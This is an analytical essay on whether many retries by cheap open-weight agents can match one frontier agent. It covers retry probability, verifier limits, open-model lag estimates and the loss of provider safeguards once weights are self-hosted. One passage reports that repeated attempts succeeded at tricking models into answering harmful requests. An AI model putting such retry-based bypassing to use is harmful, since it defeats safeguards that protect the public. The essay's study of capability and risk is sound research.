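# Whether many cheap, lagging AI agents can do the work of one frontier agent

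## The argument for substitution and the gap it has to close

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI build most of them, keep them on their own computers and sell access. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the parameters, the billions of numbers that training produces, so anyone can download, run and modify them. The best open-weight models come mostly from Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM) and DeepSeek, and they trail the frontier by some months. A lagging model is any model that matches the abilities frontier models had some months earlier.

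The lag matters for safety because control over a model depends on who hosts it. A company that hosts a model can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but nobody can do this to a copy on a stranger's server. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, however strong. Jack Clark argues in *Import AI 465* that most AI policy assumes somebody can intervene through a small number of companies, and that this assumption fails once strong open-weight models are released.

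Some people find the lag between frontier and cheap agents reassuring because careless and hostile users get the newest abilities months late, after others have had time to prepare. But these users may not have to wait. They could run many weaker agents in parallel, retry failures, keep the agents running for weeks, and perhaps get the results that one frontier agent gets today.

### Agents and time horizons

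An agent is a model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into commands, returns the results, and supplies memory, instructions and checks. Each attempt has a token budget, which limits how much text the model may read and write and so roughly measures the computing used. A token is a word or a piece of one. A fleet is many agents working on the same task or project, whether or not they communicate.

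The same model can score differently with a different harness or token budget. CAISI (2026) evaluated the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro and warns that the scores it measured on a popular software-repair test are lower than other evaluators' scores. It suspects that differences in the instructions, harness and token budget explain the gap.

The usual measure of what an agent can do is its time horizon, the length of task it completes 50% of the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR times paid professionals on most of the tasks, runs an agent six times on every task, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. Most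 tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. The horizon measures difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily run for two hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's measure counts only single, coherent pieces of work. In METR's example, a thousand one-hour maths problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. A genuinely long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix turns up a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. The measure therefore leaves out the work that is easiest for a fleet.

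The 50% is also an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR tested an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Horizons have grown fast. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) uses a new and harder set of tasks, and estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months and a longest public horizon of 27 hours.

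### The argument, and who holds it

Laid out in steps, the case for substitution goes like this:

1. Lagging models are cheap, and whoever has the weights can run as many copies as the hardware allows.
2. An agent that fails can start afresh, and a hundred agents can try at once.
3. Often one success is enough. A programmer needs one version that passes the tests; an intruder needs one way in.
4. So a user with enough attempts can get a better model's results out of a worse model.

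One successful attempt is enough only if a verifier can identify it. A verifier is anything that checks attempts, such as a test suite, a proof checker or another model. The argument also depends on the weaker model having a real chance of success on each attempt.

The bluntest version of the argument comes from louismegatron, a user of the forum LessWrong, who wrote that Chinese open models can match Western ones on METR's measure "by simply running twice". If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, at least one of n runs succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so a model that succeeds 30% of the time gets to 51% with two runs. louismegatron took p from curves fitted to METR's data for DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 Thinking, at the task lengths where rival closed models reached 50% and 80% success. Two runs closed the gap for most pairs and still cost less, the exception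 being Kimi K2 Thinking against Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% mark.

A commenter objected that louismegatron had fitted curves without running any evaluation, and that it would be surprising if runs were independent. louismegatron then looked at METR's task-by-task results for tasks of more than an hour and conceded that the method was flawed. Past a certain length, Kimi almost always failed while the closed models sometimes succeeded, so more runs would help little on those tasks. louismegatron still expects retries to help on tasks that both models can complete. Whether retries can substitute for a stronger model depends on whether the weaker model's failures are due to bad luck or inability.

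Advocates of open-model coding fleets expect that if the models make many attempts, some will succeed by luck and good tests will identify them. Meryem Arik, chief executive of Doubleword, is due to make this case at a conference on December 15, 2026. The talk's abstract, QCon AI's *The Software Factory* (2026), argues that programming work splits into parts and that tests can check every attempt, so a developer can generate many candidates and keep the ones that pass. It concludes that a swarm of open models "can significantly outperform a single closed frontier model". The abstract mentions two planned case studies but gives no figures, so for now the claim rests on this reasoning. The security researcher Stanislav Fort defends a related view, based on a study of bug-finding with cheap models.

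Other doubters think that benchmarks make the weaker models look closer than they are. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the closed frontier in July 2026, with a best guess of six. Moonshot had run all its published tests at maximum effort, which typically takes far more tokens than the leading closed models use on similar tests. Mowshowitz also thinks that the gap widens on longer tasks, which matter most for cyberattacks and automated AI research. Clark similarly suspects that open-weight models can look strong on the surface but generalise less well. Neither tested a fleet, so their doubts concern the size of the gap and leave open how much of it retries could close.

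### Four meanings of "substitute"

People who say a fleet can substitute for a frontier agent may mean that it solves the same tasks at all, or that it solves them as reliably, at the same cost, or in the same time. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

Take a simulated network attack that the best closed models completed in 6 or 7 runs out of 10 and Kimi K3 in 1 out of 10, as reported in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 can do the task at all. It is nowhere near as reliable. If its true success rate is one in ten and its runs are independent, ten runs together succeed about 65% of the time, which is where a single run of the best closed models stands. The fleet then matches on cost only if a Kimi run costs less than a tenth as much. It matches on time only if the user has the hardware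 to run all ten at once. (One success in ten runs is also a very rough estimate. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from under 1% to over 40%.)

How much failures matter depends on the user. A reckless user who loses nothing from nine failures may need only one agent in the fleet to succeed. Those failures matter a great deal to a company whose agents handle customer data, and to an attacker whose failed attempts set off alarms.

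### How large the lag is

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached its score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By then the frontier score was 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. These counts exclude models that laboratories have built but not released.

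The same method gave a lag of 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, when Moonshot published the weights. The lag grew over the next 29 days because time passed, not because the model got worse. A lag figure can describe the day of a release, today, or an average over a period, and these can differ by a month even when there is no disagreement about the models.

Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or eight points, behind the frontier on its Epoch Capabilities Index. Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the gap as widening slightly.

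Epoch's scores show how unstable any estimate of the lag in months is. GLM-5.1, released on April 7, 2026, scored 149.9, and Kimi K2.6, released two weeks later, scored 151.6. Among closed models, GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November. Treating GLM-5.1 as level with GPT-5 puts it eight months behind, while measuring Kimi K2.6, which beat GPT-5, against Gemini 3 Pro puts it five months behind. Yet the two open models are less than two points apart, and Epoch's error range for each is about ten points wide. Because the frontier moves in steps, a tiny difference in score can change which closed model an open model is compared with, and so change the estimated lag by months.

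Larger disagreements come from the choice of tests. CAISI placed DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, level with GPT-5, while DeepSeek's own figures put it level with models only two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public test of software repair, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% against 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites command-line tools in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. The next open-weight leader, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, showed the same pattern. CAISI judged it similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months, but it scored only 42% on PortBench.

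CAISI's combined scores also allow a rough check on "running twice". DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5 scores 1260, on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so their odds differ by a factor of about 12. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time and would need about nine independent attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once. That is far more than two, though nine cheap attempts may still be affordable. CAISI gave both models the same token budget, which is fair for comparing models but doesn't reflect how someone could run a fleet, since they would be free to use more tokens.

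*How far behind are open models* measures, for each of 17 benchmarks, the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open-weight model doing so. The lag is 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models train toward the public tests, deliberately or not. But part of the private gap may be an artefact of how the models are run. Evaluators who want to keep their questions secret often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty set-up there can lower the scores.

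The lag also depends on the type of task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on furniture-assembly photographs, and cyber tests have shown lags of four to seven months.

Studies even disagree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking. *How far behind are open models* finds that it has grown since January 2025, while *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) finds that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era of AI development. Both can be right, because Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open models take to match the first closed model of an era, and by then the closed frontier has usually advanced.

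Three to four months is a reasonable estimate of how far the best open-weight model trails the frontier on broad public indexes in late 2026. Six to eight months is a safer estimate for unfamiliar work, where developers have had no chance to train toward the test.

### From months to task length

How far a lag in months puts a model behind depends on the rate of progress. Mowshowitz said of the shrinking lag that "the months are denser now". If horizons double every D months, a model that is L months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(L/D). With a lag of four months and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the factor is 2^(4/3.6), or about 2.2. If the frontier model's horizon were 27 hours, the lagging model's would be about 12.5 hours.

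Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a slightly longer lag, 4.4 months, but a smaller factor, 1.74, because it uses a longer doubling time. Mozilla fitted its own curves to METR's data and got a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, and 2^(4.4/5.5) is 1.74. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag would give a factor of 2.3.

The faster rate is the better choice for late 2026 because the newer METR estimate includes progress made since February, the date of Claude Opus 4.6, Mozilla's example of a closed model with a horizon of about 12 hours. Mozilla's figures for open models look even less reliable, since METR's list of published measurements up to May 2026 includes no open-weight model later than Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Mozilla estimates that open models' horizons double every 3.9 months, which at its rate for closed models would let open models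 catch up in about eleven months. If closed models' horizons double every 3.6 months instead, open models would not catch up.

| Source | Comparison | Lag | Factor in task length, at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days | 1.8 |
| Epoch AI | Average, January–May 2026 | 4 months | 2.2 |
| Mozilla | Fit to METR data, September 2026 | 4.4 months | 2.3 |
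| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days | 3.1 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | 3.2 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | 4.7 |

The last column is calculated, and nobody has measured these horizons directly. The calculation assumes that a lag on a general index also holds on METR's kind of task, and it applies a late-2026 doubling time to some lags from the spring, when progress may have been slower. The absolute hours are even less reliable outside METR's tasks. Ramez Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% reliability, the estimates were 33 and 41 times longer than the horizons those companies saw in their own work. The ratio between two models' horizons might still hold after that correction, but Naam did not test this.

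Adding two or three agents does not by itself close a two- to threefold gap in time horizon, because METR's long tasks do not split into independent pieces. On a 27-hour task, agents with 12-hour horizons can make repeated attempts at the whole task, each with a chance of success below one half, or they can follow a plan that divides the work into shorter pieces, if someone can write one.

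## The mathematics of retries: when more attempts help and when they cannot

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an agent solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and every attempt starts afresh without seeing the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, these probabilities multiply, so all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is whatever is left, which is the formula behind "running twice":

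1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 2%, the chance that all k = 100 attempts fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%. So at least one attempt succeeds about 87% of the time.

Solving for k gives the number of attempts an agent needs, which for small p is roughly 0.7/p for an even chance of success and 3/p for a 95% chance. At p = 2%, an agent needs 35 attempts for an even chance and 149 for a 95% chance. A model with half the success rate needs about twice as many attempts, which may not matter if it costs a tenth as much to run.

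Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Benchmark tables usually label it pass@k.

### Why an average success rate hides what matters

The formula holds for one task with one value of p. Benchmarks report an average over many tasks, and retries can help two models with the same average by very different amounts.

Suppose two models both solve 10% of tasks in one attempt. The steady model has a success probability per attempt of p = 0.1 on every task. The patchy model has p = 0.2 on half the tasks and p = 0 on the rest.

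| Attempts per task | Coverage, steady model | Coverage, patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 41% | 34% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 50% |

The patchy model never passes 50% because retries cannot help on its blind spots, the tasks where its p is zero. One or two attempts per task barely distinguish the two models, so a benchmark that runs each model only once or twice poorly predicts how a large fleet would perform.

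Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove that putting the average success rate into the formula always gives an upper bound on coverage. Real coverage is lower whenever difficulty varies between tasks, because extra attempts add little on easy tasks, which the model has usually solved already, or on nearly impossible ones. Based on CAISI's scores, DeepSeek V4 Pro was estimated to need about nine attempts for an even chance on certain tasks. That estimate assumed the same success rate on all of them, so nine is a minimum.

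The error can be large. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an older open-weight model, solves an average of 27% of 128 competition maths problems per attempt. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Calculating from each problem's own success rate gives 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

After 10,000 attempts per problem, the same model's coverage is 98%, so most of those 44 problems had a tiny p and were not blind spots. Telling the two apart takes many attempts, because an agent that fails all n attempts could plausibly still have a true success rate as high as about 3/n. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, ran 32 attempts per task to separate tasks that a model cannot solve from tasks that it solves unreliably. On one task, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5-9B failed all 32 times,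 while the much larger GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times. The small model's 32 failures can't rule out a success rate of 9%, and at that rate a hundred attempts would almost certainly solve the task.

The way success rates vary across tasks can also favour the cheaper model. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test in which agents repair security flaws, gave each agent four attempts at 250 tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's single-attempt rate was 6.6 points below GPT-6 Astra's, yet over four attempts it solved slightly more tasks, 73.6% against 72.8%. GPT-6 Astra passed all four times on 138 tasks and had mixed results on only 44, so retries could add little. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had mixed results on 92 tasks and, by subtraction, passed all four times on only 92. With retries, it can therefore do about as much as GPT-6 Astra for a user who can recognise a success, but it is far less dependable for a user who can't.

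### Shared causes of failure

Repeated attempts at the same task can be very nearly independent. Bay and Yearick checked this in the logs of a small Llama model that attempted 500 maths problems 256 times each in five separate sessions. Each problem's success rate hardly changed from one session to the next.

The attempts are dependent because they share the same task and the user doesn't know its p. Each failure is therefore evidence that the model cannot do the task. With the patchy model, a user facing a random task starts with a 10% chance of success on the next attempt. After ten failures, the odds are about nine to one that the task is in the impossible half, and the chance that the eleventh attempt works has dropped to 2%.

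Attempts may also share causes of failure besides difficulty. All copies of a model have the same gaps in knowledge, and a fleet usually has one set of instructions and one harness, so a single misleading sentence or broken tool can make every agent fail. The mathematics is the same as for difficulty, in that the attempts are independent given the shared cause, and coverage is limited by how often that cause brings p to zero.

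In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers proposed having separate teams write versions of the same critical software and letting the versions vote. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the idea in 1986 by having 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than chance allowed. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents, using various models, harnesses and programming languages. Out of a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together on 429, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, which every agent had to read. Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a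 majority vote among three.

Adding a different model helps only where it succeeds on tasks that the original model keeps failing. Iyengar proves this for a fixed number of attempts. The condition is hard to meet because the same problems tend to be hard for different models. On the maths problems, mixing Llama-3-8B-Instruct with Google's Gemma-7B would have gained 5 points if their failures had been independent, but the actual gain was 1.6. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models also often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more. But models rarely fail on exactly the same tasks. On *CWE-bench*, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 33 tasks that GPT-6 Astra never did, and GPT-6 Astra solved 17 that Claude Opus 5.5 never did. The only tasks a mixed fleet can never solve are those on which every model in it has no chance. Such tasks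 may exist. Iyengar counts 26 of the 500 software issues in SWE-Bench Verified that none of 175 submitted systems resolved, though each system tried only once, and an issue with a faulty hidden test would also go unresolved.

### Where power laws come from

On any single task, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially, because each additional attempt cuts it by the same factor. But the share of a whole benchmark that remains unsolved after k attempts often falls far more slowly, as a power law proportional to k^(−b) for some constant b. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

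Suppose p, the chance of solving a task on a single attempt, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks. The share still unsolved after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). That leaves 9% of tasks after ten attempts and 1% after a hundred. If every task had p = 0.5 instead, the average single-attempt success rate would be the same, but ten attempts would leave only 0.1%. More tasks remain in the evenly spread case because some are very hard. The easy tasks are solved in the first few attempts, and almost all of those left after many attempts have p close to zero.

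Schaeffer and colleagues prove more generally that the share of tasks left unsolved after k attempts falls like k^(−b) when the density of tasks near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1), where p is the chance of solving a task in one attempt. Under mild conditions, this is the only case in which it falls that way. A smaller b means more very hard tasks. Halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many for b = 1 and four times as many for b = 0.5. With b = 0.5, if 100 attempts per task leave 20% of tasks unsolved, getting to 10% takes 400 attempts and getting to 5% takes 1,600.

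This pattern appeared in maths problems and in attempts to trick models into answering harmful requests. The exception, Llama 3 8B, supports the explanation. It answered every harmful request within the allowed number of attempts, so it had no group of very hard cases, and its curve fell faster than any power law.

A fleet of lagging models may therefore keep increasing its coverage for a very long time, at an ever higher price per task. If the models can never solve some of the tasks, coverage levels off below 100%.

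### Recognising the correct attempt

Coverage counts a task as solved if any attempt is correct, but the user still has to find that attempt. Selection means choosing one attempt without being told which is correct, and in practice it relies on some verifier.

A proof checker never accepts a false proof, so when one is available, coverage equals the success rate. Most verifiers are less reliable. Test suites miss bugs, and models used as judges can favour wrong answers that look right.

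Without a verifier, the usual fallback is to vote among the attempts. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and spreads the rest across other answers. A vote among a thousand attempts will nearly always pick that wrong answer, even though about 300 of the attempts are correct. Bay and Yearick prove that voting converges to the model's most common answer, so its accuracy cannot exceed the share of problems on which that answer is right. On the other problems, more attempts make the vote more likely to be wrong. In the small Llama model's logs, coverage reached 88% with 256 attempts, while voting levelled off at 45% after about 64.

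*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) works out what a selector would need in order to do better. It first shows that good coverage does not imply that anyone can recognise a correct attempt. In the smallest version of its example, there are two possible answers, one right and one wrong, and the model gives each half the time. Ten attempts almost certainly include the right answer. But the attempts look the same whichever answer is right, so a selector that sees only the attempts can do no better than a coin toss, however many it sees. It needs information from another source, such as running the code or reading the repository.

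Their positive result is that this information can be weak. Suppose a judge, shown a good candidate and a bad one, picks the good one with probability 1/2 + σ. After r independent votes, the majority is wrong with probability at most e^(−2rσ²). If the judge is right 60% of the time, σ is 0.1, and this bound is about 13% with 101 votes and 0.24% with 301. A judge that is right 55% of the time needs four times as many votes for the same bound.

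This requires the votes to be independent and the judge to lean the right way on every pair of a good and a bad candidate, but real judges sometimes fail to do so. When Iyengar examined eight model judges on wrong answers to MATH-500, a set of maths problems, a third of those answers were each accepted by at least six of the judges. For such answers, adding more judges makes a wrong verdict more certain. Extra judging lowers the best achievable accuracy when it multiplies the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. On MATH-500, going from one judge to the majority of nine judge calls multiplied the rate by 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for right ones, so it gained nothing. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the factors were 0.75 for wrong answers and 1.07 for right ones, and the extra judging clearly helped.

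Weaker models may also be worse at recognizing correct work, which is a handicap when a fleet checks its own attempts. Suvarna and colleagues gave small models and GLM-5.2 the same sets of attempts to choose from, and the small models were worse at finding the successful ones.

### The error bound, term by term

Sunkaraneni and colleagues put coverage and selection together for tasks that take several steps. At each step their system draws k candidate actions from the model. It asks m critics about each candidate and drops any that a critic rejects. It then holds r votes on every remaining pair and carries out the action that wins the most pairs. A candidate counts as good if it leaves the task solvable and brings it closer to completion. The chance that the whole task fails is at most

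L × [B + R_k + k² · e^(−βm − 2rσ²)]

- L is the largest number of steps the task can take. The bound adds up the risk at each step and does not need the steps to be independent.
- B is the blind-spot floor: the chance, at the worst step, that the model cannot produce a good candidate at all. Neither k, m nor r appears in it.
- R_k is bad luck. The model could have produced a good candidate, but none of the k draws was one. If every draw is good with probability p, this is (1 − p)^k again, and it shrinks to nothing as k grows.
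- The last term is selection error. β is the lowest chance that a critic rejects a bad candidate, and σ is the judge's edge over a coin toss. Critics and votes shrink this term exponentially. The k² is there because more candidates make more pairs in which a bad one might win.

Suppose a model is right 10% of the time on a one-step task with no blind spot, and it produces 40 candidates. The chance that all 40 are wrong is 0.9^40, or 1.5%. Suppose also that each critic catches a bad candidate only 20% of the time and the judge is right 60% of the time. With 20 critics per candidate and 401 votes per pair of candidates, selection error is at most 1%, so the system fails at most about 2.5% of the time. That is a low failure rate for such weak components, but it takes thousands of judgments, with up to 800 from the critics and 401 votes on each pair of surviving candidates. If there were also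 a 30% chance that the task is a blind spot, the bound could not go below 30% however many attempts, critics and votes the user added.

This version assumes that critics never reject good work. If each of the m critics rejects good work with probability up to γ, the bound for each step grows by mγ. With 20 critics and γ = 1%, the increase is 20 percentage points, so adding critics eventually does harm.

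Sunkaraneni and colleagues show that a verifier for complete answers need not provide a usable critic for partial ones. Their example is the puzzle of setting a logic circuit's inputs so that its output is true. Checking a full set of inputs is quick, but deciding whether a half-filled set can still be completed is, in general, as hard as solving the puzzle (it is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all cases). Similarly, an agent with a good final test suite may be unable to tell, halfway through a project, whether its work so far can still lead to a correct result. The factor L is also only a crude account of how errors build up over long tasks.

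A user can partly diagnose which term caused a failure. If the selector missed a correct attempt, better judging would help. If no attempt was correct, the cause is either a blind spot or bad luck, and no finite number of attempts is enough to distinguish them with certainty. In the paper's main software experiment, most of the remaining failures had no correct attempt.

### The limit set by an imperfect verifier

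Many coding fleets would use a simpler procedure, which is to retry until an attempt passes the tests. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows that this procedure has a limit that no budget can remove.

Suppose 10% of attempts are correct, and the tests accept all of those and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, the tests accept all 100 correct ones and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 69% of the accepted attempts are correct. Running 10,000 attempts multiplies both accepted counts by ten, so the share stays at 69%.

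Iyengar gives the exact formula for a limited number of attempts. If a is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s is the chance that it is accepted at all, then the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N attempts is (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N). For the example above:

| Attempts | With a perfect verifier | With 5% false acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 41% | 37% |
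| 10 | 65% | 55% |
| 20 | 88% | 66% |
| 50 | 99% | 69% |

The flaw is hardly noticeable with few attempts. It matters more on harder tasks, because there are more wrong attempts to let through. The earlier agent with p = 2% and a hundred attempts has 87% coverage, but with these tests it delivers a correct answer only 29% of the time. For nine in ten accepted answers to be right, the tests could let through no more than about one in 440 wrong attempts.

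A weaker model therefore cannot match a stronger one, however many attempts it gets, if its answers that pass the tests are correct less often than the stronger model's single attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found such cases on short Python exercises. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to check whether those programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. The models date from 2024 or earlier and the original tests were limited, so the scores are a poor guide to today's agents, but the condition does not depend on them.

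Iyengar reports that a stronger model's wrong programs pass the tests more often, with rates ranging from 1.5% for the weak Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This and the previous finding can both be true, because a strong model's mistakes are subtler but it makes few of them. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its errors pass, about 3% of its accepted work is wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its errors pass, about 12% of its accepted work is wrong.

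Retrying until a program passes the tests also makes accepted answers less trustworthy. In Stroebl and colleagues' simple model of Llama 3.1 8B, 58% of tasks are easy and each attempt at them succeeds 87% of the time. The rest are hard, and each attempt succeeds 13% of the time. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones, so about 4% of accepted programs are wrong on easy tasks, compared with 63% on hard ones. The chance that a task is hard rises from 42% before any attempt to 83% after one rejection and 97% after two. From the third attempt on, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right.

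A user has no reason to stop retrying if wrong answers do no harm, but if they do, only a limited number of attempts is worthwhile, even when computing is free. When the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a right one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in the experiment. When it was ten times the benefit, the best number was zero for almost every model.

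Choosing the highest-scoring attempt, instead of any attempt that passes, still leaves a limit, but that limit depends on how often the very top-scoring answers are right. Iyengar found that one scoring system, used this way, beat the model judges on maths but did worse than a single judge call on the science questions.

The limit disappears only when the verifier accepts no wrong attempts. A proof checker meets that standard if the statement it checks is the one the user cares about. An intruder may come close too, since a working login is hard to mistake for a failed one. A company that asks a fleet to build a feature usually has a test suite written in advance, and few companies will have measured how often those tests accept the fleet's mistakes.

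## How errors accumulate over long tasks

The retry formula uses a single probability of success for each attempt. On a long task, that probability depends on many steps. If a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability s, and any failed step ruins the run, then the whole run succeeds with probability s^n.

Evaluators use a simulated network intrusion with 32 steps in security tests. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete all 32 steps in 19% of its runs, and an agent that does so 90% of the time would complete them in 3%. For a 90% chance of at least one complete run, the first agent needs about 11 runs and the second about 66, so doubling the error rate per step from 5% to 10% multiplies the number of runs needed by six.

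Retrying single steps takes far less work than retrying whole runs. Suppose the weaker agent checks each step and can try it up to three times. All three tries fail with probability 0.1³, so each step succeeds 99.9% of the time and the whole run about 97% of the time. A run takes about 36 tries on average, compared with 2,112 steps for 66 full runs. The stronger agent reaches 99.6% with the same checks and retries, so the gap almost disappears.

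But a second try only helps if the agent or its harness notices the error before later steps build on it, and if the agent can undo it. The second try also needs a real chance of success, which it lacks on the kinds of problems the agent consistently gets wrong. A program that fails to compile is easy to notice and fix, but a misread requirement can go unnoticed for hours, and an intruder can't take back a login attempt that set off an alarm. If the check misses half of the errors, the 90% agent completes 18% of its runs instead of 97%.

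### The half-life model

METR's data record whether an agent finished a task, not how it did on each step. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a model that connects the two. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with task length measured by the time a skilled human would need. The agent's chance of success therefore falls exponentially with task length, with a half-life equal to its 50% time horizon. An agent with horizon h completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/h).

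Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord's explanation is that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model roughly fits METR's early data. It predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord's curves appeared to fit the success rates of six agents about as well as METR's own curves did, though Ord did no formal statistical comparison.

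A four-month lag is estimated to make a weaker agent's horizon 2.2 times shorter than a stronger agent's, or roughly half as long. If it is exactly half as long, then on a task that matches the stronger agent's horizon, the stronger agent succeeds half the time and the weaker one a quarter of the time. The weaker agent therefore needs about 3 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. On a task five times as long, the stronger agent succeeds once in 32 attempts and the weaker one once in 1,024, so they need about 22 and 710 attempts, respectively, for an even chance.

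In this model, the weaker agent's success rate is always the square of the stronger agent's, and the number of weaker-agent attempts needed to replace one stronger-agent attempt grows with the length of the task. If the frontier horizon is 27 hours, five times that is 135 hours, or more than three weeks of full-time human work.

### Whether the failure rate falls during a task

A constant failure rate implies that 80% horizons are about 3 times shorter than 50% horizons, but they are 4 to 6 times shorter in a later version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). In February 2026 Ord dropped the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a new analysis fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, whose shape parameter lets the failure rate change during a task. A shape of 1 means a constant rate, and anything lower means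 a falling one. The estimated shape was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If these estimates are right, agents do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on short ones.

This would greatly reduce the number of attempts a fleet needs. With a shape parameter of 0.6, the weaker agent in the comparison would need 11 attempts instead of 710 on a task five times as long as the stronger agent's horizon.

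But the curve may flatten for a different reason, which Ord raised in a 2025 footnote. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. The long tasks that agents complete are mostly the easier ones, so average success falls slowly even if the failure rate stays constant within each task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve like METR's cannot distinguish these two explanations if it is shallow enough (roughly, if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon). Even a failure rate that rises during each task could produce the same curve.

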